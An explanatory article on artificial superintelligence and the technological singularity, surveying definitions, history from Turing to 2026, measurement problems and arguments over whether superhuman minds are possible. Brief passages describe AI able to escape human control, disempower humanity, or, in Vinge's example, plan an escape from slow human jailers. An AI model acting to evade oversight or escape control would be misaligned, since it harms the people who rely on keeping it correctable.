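# Artificial superintelligence as the goal of AI research, and the idea of a technological singularity

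## The terms and the history behind them

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The technological singularity is a supposed break in human history that accelerating technology or superhuman AI would cause, and beyond which nobody could forecast. Mathematicians raised both ideas in the 1950s and 1960s. For decades afterwards, people discussed them mostly outside universities, in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Since 2023, several leading AI companies have said they intend to build superintelligence.

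### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

In discussions of superintelligence and the singularity, intelligence means success at reaching goals across many kinds of task. By this definition, a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else has very little intelligence, much less than an ordinary office worker who can learn new software, calm an angry customer and plan a journey.

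This definition is based only on results. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), also stipulated that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Other philosophers, including John Searle, had argued that a machine might copy everything a person does and still understand nothing. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on that, because a system whose outputs look superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it had any inner life.

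Chalmers acknowledges that the definition assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Nobody has a scale that ranks a dog, a calculator and a lawyer by a single number, but a rough comparison, task by task, is enough for most purposes. Chalmers also treats speed as separate from intelligence, so running the same machine on a faster chip does not make it more intelligent. This distinction is harder to maintain if intelligence means reaching goals, because many goals have deadlines.

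Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most intellectual work. A single AGI could, for example, keep a firm's accounts and translate its contracts about as well as the people who now do those jobs. Because "roughly" and "most" are imprecise, people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

Superintelligence is well above that level. A superintelligent system would prove theorems better than the best mathematicians and negotiate better than the best diplomats. In his 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Other writers set a higher or lower threshold.

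Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors, whether or not humans also take part. For example, an AI might design a better training method for the next model, which then finds an even better one. If the rounds follow one another quickly and the gains stay large, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as each generation of AI designs a better one. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each round might yield less than the one before.

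Early attempts to build such a self-improving loop had little success. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, describes two. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several problem areas, but Lenat had not been able to make it find good rules of thumb for itself.

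### How current AI systems work

Today's debate centres on large language models. Each is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry because they help it predict the text, without developers programming them in.

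In a second phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to the better ones more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of mathematics and programming.

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to an ordinary program that treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a web page or running code. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next step. It repeats this until the job is done or the budget runs out.

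Solomonoff remarked in 1985 that training a very intelligent machine would cost a lot but training the next one would cost very little, since the contents of memory can easily be copied from one machine to another. The same is true of a model's weights. A company with one capable agent can run thousands of copies, if it has enough computers, and can set some of them to work on the next model. In practice, recursive self-improvement would probably involve agents writing training code and running experiments for a successor, rather than a single program rewriting itself.

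### A short chronology

The fear that machines might overtake people is older than the computer. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, opens the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that humans were building their own successors. These are the main dates since then:

- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", in words that Muehlhauser quotes.
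- 1958: The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race".
- 1965: The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, and he named the result an "intelligence explosion".
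- 1983: The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" in *Omni* magazine for the moment when humans create intelligences greater than their own, a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives as its earliest example.
- 1985: Solomonoff wrote down equations in which artificial computer scientists speed up the improvement of computers until their numbers reach infinity on a definite date.
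- 1993: Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.
- 2005: The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, described a coming period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly.
- 2010: Chalmers recast Good's reasoning as a numbered argument, so that critics could see which premise they had to deny.
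- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership.
- 2023 onwards: OpenAI's leaders published proposals for governing superintelligence, and the word then passed into the names of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta set up in 2025.

Good had already sketched the intelligence explosion in 1959, as Muehlhauser notes, and von Neumann came close to the idea in lectures in 1949. He described a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines, below which each machine can make only simpler ones and above which a machine could produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". In his later paper, Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that looks accurate today. His attitude to the prospect was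 mixed. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he called it the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Early forecasts of dates have a mixed record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, predicted a singularity by 2021, in an essay now labeled "obsolete". Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that window has four years left. Chalmers was the most cautious. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, though he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat better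 than even.

### Why the two ideas are separate

The history gives little support for treating superintelligence and the singularity as the same event, as writers often do. The sentence on the singularity in Ulam's 1958 obituary of von Neumann does not mention thinking machines. It summarises a conversation between the two men about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", and the sentence before it concerns von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. The famous phrase may not be von Neumann's own. Vinge treats the words as Ulam's paraphrase, whereas Kurzweil prints them as something von Neumann "was quoted as saying". Von Neumann's 1949 lectures show that he had thought about machines that build better machines, but nothing in the obituary connects that idea with the singularity.

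Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from von Neumann's. He wrote in 1993 that von Neumann appeared to have "normal progress" in mind, and he told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that the older notion was "not quite the same thing". Vinge considered the superhuman mind the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

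Yet a glut of that kind might be enough for a singularity in von Neumann's sense. Solomonoff lists what the previous hundred years had brought, from relativity and the aeroplane to nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers, and asks the reader to imagine it all arriving in a single year. He expected change on roughly this scale from a scientific community a hundred times as large as the one he knew. His route to it begins with about ten thousand copies of a machine no better at problem-solving than a human scientist. The upheaval could therefore come from the number of machines, even if none of them exceeded the human level, though some would call such a group a superintelligence in its own right.

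Superintelligence could also arrive without a break in history. Suppose engineers build a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, but only after decades of steady progress, with each improvement requiring more resources than the last. Suppose too that factories still take years to build and medical trials still have to wait for patients to recover. Such a world would change a great deal, but it might even be easier to forecast than ours. Solomonoff expected very intelligent machines to predict the results of social action much better than people can, because they would have better models and more computing power. He also saw limits, mainly that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes.

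Vinge's version does not strictly need artificial superintelligence either. He named other routes to a superhuman mind: large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that building on human minds would very likely be easier than pure AI.

How closely superintelligence and the singularity are related depends on what one means by "singularity". They are most closely related in Chalmers's usage, where the word refers to Good's intelligence explosion. Even in that sense, people could in principle reach superintelligence through their own slow engineering, without any explosion. In the wider senses the two ideas are less closely related, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the other. For example, a long record of accelerating economic growth does not show that anyone can build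 a machine that outdoes every living mathematician, and such a machine would not make the next century impossible to forecast.

As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that develop them. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that models at Anthropic, a leading developer, were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, mostly because agents were helping with research. No public system yet far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

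## What counts as superintelligence

Everyone who defines superintelligence compares machines with people, but the definitions differ on which people, which tasks and how large the gap must be. As a result, a system that some researchers at Google DeepMind would place far below superintelligence could be illegal to build under a bill that two members of the US Congress proposed in 2026.

### The main definitions

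In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is the oldest definition still in common use. It requires the machine to far outdo the best individual person at every intellectual activity, so a machine that fell short only at telling jokes would not qualify.

Bostrom's 2014 definition is slightly more lenient. It covers any intellect that far outperforms humans at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" leaves room for a few weak spots, and "any intellect" would include an enhanced human brain as well as a machine. Bostrom's 1998 essay used "the best human brains" as the comparison, but the 2014 definition refers only to "humans", which could mean a typical person, the best person or everybody together.

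Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A machine slightly better than every living person at everything would therefore be AI+ but not AI++.

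Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework uses percentiles instead. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A general system reaches the top level, Level 5 or "Superhuman", if it outperforms all humans, even slightly.

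*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from another group at Google DeepMind, sets a far higher bar. On virtually every kind of task, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must also finish at least ten times sooner. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

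Lawmakers have proposed much lower thresholds. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines a superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three traits: it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, it can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains or tasks, and it could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it either matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

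The second of those tests concerns danger, and so does the definition in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. The draft accompanies a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. It covers any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal with the same aim, instead defines superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that excelled at virology and deception but was worse than humans at poetry might meet the draft treaty's definition but not this one.

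Nobody could safely test whether a system can destroy humanity, and the treaty does not rely on such a test. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and presume that unauthorised work beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. The Senate bill also ties its duties to an amount of computing, 10^26 operations, rather than to its own definition.

Companies use the word more loosely. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, described superintelligence in *Fortune* as AI that would potentially be "wiser than all of humanity combined". That is the journalists' paraphrase, and no company commits to it in the article. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, defined the company's own goal, "humanist superintelligence", as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities" that always serve people. This definition describes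 the system's intended purpose but sets no testable threshold.

### Where the definitions disagree

Definitions of superintelligence set very different standards depending on whether they compare a machine with one person or with many. Companies regularly design airliners, which no individual can do, so a machine could beat every individual at every task and still achieve less than a large engineering firm. Good, Chalmers and the Levels of AGI framework compare the machine with individuals. Genewein and colleagues compare it with a group the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, and *Fortune*'s paraphrase compares it with the human species.

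A group's ability also depends on when it lived. If we count what people can do together, with writing, schools and computers, humanity today is already far more intelligent than humanity 100,000 years ago. In a commentary on Chalmers's argument, the economist Robin Hanson used this point to suggest that cultural development and rising IQ scores would be enough by themselves to reach AI++. Chalmers replied that this would take too long. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and at that rate they would rise only 90 points in 300 years. He also saw no reason to expect culture to repeat the gains of the last 100,000 years within a few centuries. In any case, he had set the human baseline at present standards.

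Tools also make the human baseline less clear. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. Whether the person and workstation together count as human or superhuman is a matter of convention, but a definition of superintelligence has to specify which.

Definitions also differ in which tasks they count. Good included every intellectual activity. The Levels of AGI framework, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it, concentrates on tasks with real-world value, which may be social, economic or artistic. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not required. A stricter limit to economically valuable work would be easier to check, since wages and prices show what people will pay for, but it would leave out raising a child or comforting a friend. At the other extreme,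 Genewein and colleagues draw on the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate. The score gives more weight to simpler tasks, but most of the tasks it covers would interest nobody.

Definitions also differ on whether to measure results or learning. The Levels of AGI framework classifies systems only by what they can do. The AI researcher François Chollet regards intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sums up as capability per unit of input. If two systems got the same mark in a chemistry exam, one after reading ten textbooks and the other after reading ten million, Chollet would call the first much more intelligent. On his view, a machine could outperform every expert and still be less intelligent than they are, because it needed so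 much more material to learn from. Results are the better guide to a machine's effect on the job market next year, while learning efficiency matters more for new problems with little training data.

These differences are wide enough that what one source calls AGI, another may call superintelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists definitions of AGI, including one that requires an AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". Most people would call that superintelligence. The two US bills apply the word "superintelligence" to machines that only match people, which most researchers would call AGI.

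### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system might surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, as Leo and Pablo put it in the online reference entry *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

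Each has its own limitations. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, an hour-long laboratory test would seem to last about six weeks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, mentions Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might cope by being very small or living in a virtual world. A collective can improve by adding members or organising them better, and it works best on jobs that divide into parts many workers can do at once, such as checking a million contracts. But some problems do not divide, and if a proof depends on one person holding several difficult ideas in mind together, a thousand people who each understand one idea may never find it. For this reason, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* allows that a quality superintelligence, and perhaps a fast one, could solve problems beyond any collective.

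Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993, between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but faster. Strong superhumanity involves a deeper difference that he found hard to describe, so he used the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of canine thought would add up to a single human insight, and clearly expected the answer to be no. He complained that much speculation about superintelligence assumed only the weak kind.

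The dog example shows that speed cannot replace every missing ability. It is weaker evidence that a fast human mind would get stuck, because people, unlike dogs, write down what they learn, build instruments and teach one another. Human knowledge has grown enormously this way over the last few thousand years, with little change in the brain. A fast human mind with a good library might go on making discoveries for a very long time. Vinge thought that even a "weak" superintelligence could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. While a jailer spent one minute considering a request, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan an escape.

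### Five hard cases

Whether a hard case counts as superintelligence can depend heavily on the wording of the definition. The table applies eight definitions to five such cases: a chess engine; a competent human mind that runs a thousand times faster on a computer; a company with 100,000 employees; a million cooperating copies of one AI model, each about as good as a competent professional; and a system that proves famous theorems but fails at simple practical judgement. The verdicts are rough, and several depend on details the definitions don't specify.

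| Definition | Chess engine | Fast human mind | Large company | Million copies | Theorem prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Unclear | No | Probably not | No |
| Bostrom (2014) | No | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Chalmers, AI++ | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Levels of AGI, Level 5 | No | Depends on time limits | No | Unclear | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No | Probably | No |
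| U.S. Senate bill | No | Probably | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Sanders and Casar | No | Yes | No | Yes | Arguably |
| If Anyone Builds It, draft treaty | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Definitions of superintelligence exclude chess engines because they can play only one game. Genewein and colleagues explicitly rule out AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In the Levels of AGI framework, a chess engine is superhuman but "narrow". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing all systems into narrow and general, because a program that mastered every board game would be just as "narrow" as one that played only chess. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

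Definitions of superintelligence disagree about whether to include a copy of a human mind that runs much faster than the original. Bostrom counts it as a "speed superintelligence". Chalmers excludes it because he treats speed as separate from intelligence. Under the Levels of AGI framework, the answer might depend on whether the tests are timed. With a limit of one hour per question, the copy gets the equivalent of six weeks and beats nearly everyone, but with no limit it does only as well as the person it copies.

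The fast mind is too weak to meet Genewein and colleagues' standard. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years. A superintelligence should need only a tenth of the time, but in one year the fast mind does 1,000 person-years of thinking, which is too little by a factor of at least 100. It saves the hours that the experts spend in meetings, but that would hardly make up the difference.

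Seven of the eight definitions exclude large companies because they cover only machines. Bostrom's covers any intellect, and he accepts in his book that an organisation with enough collective intelligence would be a collective superintelligence. Companies can design aircraft and run supply chains that no individual could manage. But no existing company could qualify under Leo and Pablo's wording, because a superintelligence must vastly outstrip "current cognitive systems", which include existing companies. A company is also not reliably better than its best employee at work that can't be divided. For example, a committee of a hundred novelists would probably write a worse book than one great novelist.

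Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow millions of instances of a model to count as one superintelligence. Even at human speed, a million copies would put in ten times the 100,000 person-years of the smallest expert group in a single year. They could also share what they learned far more easily than people can. But they might share blind spots too, and a million copies that all make the same mistake are no better at catching it than one. It is less clear whether a million copies would count as a superintelligence on Chalmers's ladder. Nobody thinks that a million mice add up to a human mathematician, so a million competent professionals may not add up to something as far above a human as a human is above a mouse. However, professionals, unlike mice, can divide up a research project and read each other's notes.

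The theorem prover is the case closest to today's technology. OpenAI's models constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, one of several 2026 results in mathematics that Genewein and colleagues list. Suppose such a model also books a wheelchair user into a hotel without a lift. Reinforcement learning could well produce such uneven abilities because, as Ord points out, performance may level off on tasks where no computer can check the answers.

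Good, Bostrom and Chalmers would all deny that the theorem prover is superintelligent, and it might not even be an AGI. But it could meet the Sanders–Casar bill's definition, because a model that fails at hotel bookings may still match people across "a broad range" of tasks. On a literal reading, the best public models of 2026 arguably do so already. A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it, but a ban on "superintelligence" in the bill's sense could forbid much of today's AI.

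Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already exceed people in many respects but lack breadth. Since AI ability is uneven, a machine that has just reached the human level at its worst subjects may be far above that level at most others. The step from AGI to superintelligence could therefore be smaller than the two definitions suggest, at least when machines are compared with individual people.

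### Whether intelligence fits on a numerical scale

People often speak of a machine ten times or a thousand times smarter than a human. Such comparisons assume that intelligence can be measured in ratios, not just ranked. The order in which three runners finish, for example, doesn't show whether the winner was twice as fast as the loser. A stopwatch would show this, but there may be no comparable quantity to measure for intelligence, even if everyone agreed on how to rank every AI system. Ord thinks researchers have largely overlooked this problem.

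Ord's example is chess. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. Behind the ratings lies a simple model that gives each player a strength, such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 10 has odds of 10 to 1 against a player of strength 1. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, adjusted so that the numbers resemble those of an older system:

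Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

Suppose that a chess program starts at 2,000 points and gains 100 points every year, while one human opponent stays at 2,000. Leaving out draws, the same progress looks like this:

| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating the human | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
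| 3 | 2,300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The Elo rating rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year. The share of games won rises quickly at first and then hardly at all. All three columns accurately describe the same program playing the same games, so a newspaper could report that progress in chess was steady, explosive or nearly over.

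It is equally unclear how many times better the program has become after four years. Dividing 2,400 by 2,000 gives 1.2, but this ratio is meaningless because the constant in the rating formula is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would lower the ratio to 1.13 without changing the result of any game. The ratio of the strengths is 10, which describes only the odds of winning and doesn't imply that the program understands chess ten times as well.

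Temperature once posed a similar problem. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is just the freezing point of water. Ratios of temperature made sense only after physicists found an absolute zero. Nobody has found anything comparable for intelligence. The Legg–Hutter score is a number with a maximum, reached by a theoretical agent called AIXI that no computer could run exactly. But the score depends on how one weights the tasks, and taking its logarithm would change the ratios between systems while keeping them in the same order.

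The choice of scale affects some definitions of superintelligence. Level 5 of the DeepMind framework uses percentiles, which need only a ranking, so rescaling doesn't affect it. It does affect Chalmers's AI++, which must be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. On an invented scale where a mouse scores 1 and the cleverest human scores 100, AI++ begins at 199 if equal gaps mean equal differences, but at 10,000 if they mean equal ratios. Chalmers knew that rescaling could also undermine his argument for an intelligence explosion. He answered that only measures close to our intuitive idea of intelligence are relevant, but intuition offers little help in choosing between differences and ratios.

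Whether AI is improving exponentially or its progress is slowing therefore depends on the scale used. Ord notes that some measures can even go to infinity harmlessly, as the average time between errors does when a system stops making errors. Claims about specific quantities, such as the cost of a correct answer or the hours a system needs for a given job, are safer. Both quantities have natural units and a true zero, so a machine that does the job in half the time is twice as fast.

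### Whether there is a single thing to measure

A deeper objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. Minds have many abilities, such as memory, planning and tact, and nothing in nature determines how to combine them into one score. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, says the book's biggest problem is that it lacks any substantial discussion of what intelligence is, and identifies three quite different conceptions of intelligence in it.

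There is some reason to speak of general intelligence in humans, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a common factor called *g*, though critics reply that *g* is an artefact of the statistics. Chalmers observes that even if *g* is real, abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. A person who can prove a famous theorem can almost always choose a suitable hotel, but a machine could do one without the other. Existing tests do not settle how closely machine abilities are linked. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, finds that these tests miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes a list of cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

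Chalmers accepts that the objection might be right, but argues that it matters little because one can talk about specific abilities instead of intelligence. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and better programmers are proportionately better at creating systems that program, then programming ability could increase from one generation of machines to the next. If scientific reasoning, or another ability we care about, improves with programming ability, it will increase too.

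The argument depends heavily on that second "if", as Chalmers recognises. He finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise in this way than the capacity to be happy, and he suspects that intelligence, depending on how one measures it, may be tied more closely to skill at calculation than to wisdom. In the argument's favour, he adds that the link between abilities need hold only for some type of machine that we could build, not for every possible mind. Nor does a machine need to have the second ability itself, provided that it gets better at designing other machines that do, just as a programmer with no tact might still write a tactful program.

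The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something that humans care about. His reply seems right for most practical purposes, because machines that far surpassed us at medicine, engineering and war would still concern us even if a less human-centred test ranked them lower.

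Chalmers's argument no longer depends on a disputed concept if it refers to specific abilities instead of intelligence, but its conclusion is then weaker. A rapid rise in programming ability would count as superintelligence, in Good's sense or Bostrom's, only if nearly every other intellectual ability rose with it. A forecast of superintelligence therefore becomes a set of forecasts about mathematics, medical research, diplomacy and many other fields, and these could come true decades apart.

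## Whether minds far beyond the human level are possible

Superintelligence would be impossible if human thinking relied on something that no machine can have, or if the best human minds were already close to the limit for any mind. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) list three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it, including whether non-biological intelligence is possible. They regard the disagreement as more philosophical than technical.

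Chalmers begins his 2010 argument with the premises that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, and that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. A third premise, about machines that design better machines, leads from there to superintelligence. He adds the condition that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

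### Copying a brain

Chalmers relies most on brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws like those of any other organ, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. If intelligence is measured by behaviour, a simulation that behaves like a person is as intelligent as a person. The engineers would not need a theory of thought, just as someone can copy a page of Greek without being able to read it.

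Searle doubted that such a machine would understand anything, but his doubt is about consciousness, not performance. The same is true of an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that only looks up a stored reply to each possible conversation. A cancer drug would work even if the machine that designed it had no inner life. Whether a machine is conscious affects how people ought to treat it, but not whether it can outperform them.

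Doubts about whether a machine could be conscious are reasons to doubt how well it could perform only if a non-physical mind helps to produce behaviour. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares the brain to a radio, where damage to the circuits can stop the music even though the music comes from somewhere else. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects the brain in ways nobody could emulate, though he doesn't consider the matter settled. Even if Klainerman's comparison is right, it doesn't rule out a machine that does what the brain does, since people can build radios.

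Another objection rests on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, while a machine bound by the rules cannot prove it. The usual reply is that the person must first know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose drew a similar conclusion to Lucas's and suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thinks both arguments fail. Even if Penrose were right, the brain would still be a physical mechanism, and engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes.

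The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill does not consist of following explicit rules. A good driver, for example, doesn't consult a list before braking. This was a strong criticism of the AI of the time, which relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. But Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's language models are such networks, so his objection applies mainly to a method that leading developers no longer rely on.

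In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is too complex to model mathematically well enough to run on a computer. But an emulation only has to behave as some person might, not predict what one particular brain will do next, just as a climate simulation can produce realistic storms without forecasting any real one. A machine also does not have to work like a brain at all. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though this may not count as mastery.

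When a commentator raised a similar worry about complexity, Chalmers roughly estimated that good simulations of individual brain cells and their connections would exist by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever structure remained, and one more for the body and its surroundings. Simulating the body and its surroundings also answers critics such as Klainerman, who think that intelligence needs a body or a culture. If it does, engineers can give the AI a robot body and company, or simulate both. Klainerman doubts that cameras and mechanical limbs would supply anything like hunger or pain. He may be right, but it is hard to see why designing a better battery, for example, would require having felt them.

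### What evolution shows

Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

The weak point of the evolutionary argument is that human intelligence may have evolved by luck. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will live on one of those planets, so we can infer little about the difficulty from evolution's success here. Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised this problem in a commentary, and also pointed to evidence unaffected by it. Octopuses solve problems well, although their line split from ours long before either had much of a brain. This suggests that evolution can produce at least some intelligence repeatedly, but it is not evidence about the last step to the human level. Chalmers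 concluded that the evolutionary argument deserves only a secondary role.

### From the human level to beyond it

Whether the first human-level AI leads to smarter systems depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, because people can nearly always improve a program or give a learning system more to learn from.

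Brain emulation fails this test because even a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. So the method that best supports Chalmers's first premise gives little direct support to his second. He answers that emulations could still help, because researchers could run them fast or in large groups and experiment on them. He also thinks that if AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. Events since 2010 have favoured this second answer, as machine learning has become the leading route to AI and developers have extended it many times with larger networks, more data and better training methods.

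The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough for the second premise, which requires only a machine somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Anyone who denies even that must hold that people are already as intelligent as any system can be, or that our ability to build minds runs out at exactly our own level, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

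### How much room there is above the brain

The size of the birth canal and the energy available from food limit the human brain. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Today's chips need far more energy than a brain for many tasks, but data centre owners can keep adding more chips.

Brains are also slow compared with computers. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at most, so they take over a millisecond to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre covers about 250 kilometres in that time, so a machine about 250 kilometres across could pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

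The practical advantage is smaller than these ratios. A neural network needs an enormous number of processor cycles to produce one word, while the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections work at the same time. Language models write much faster than people, but nowhere near ten million times faster.

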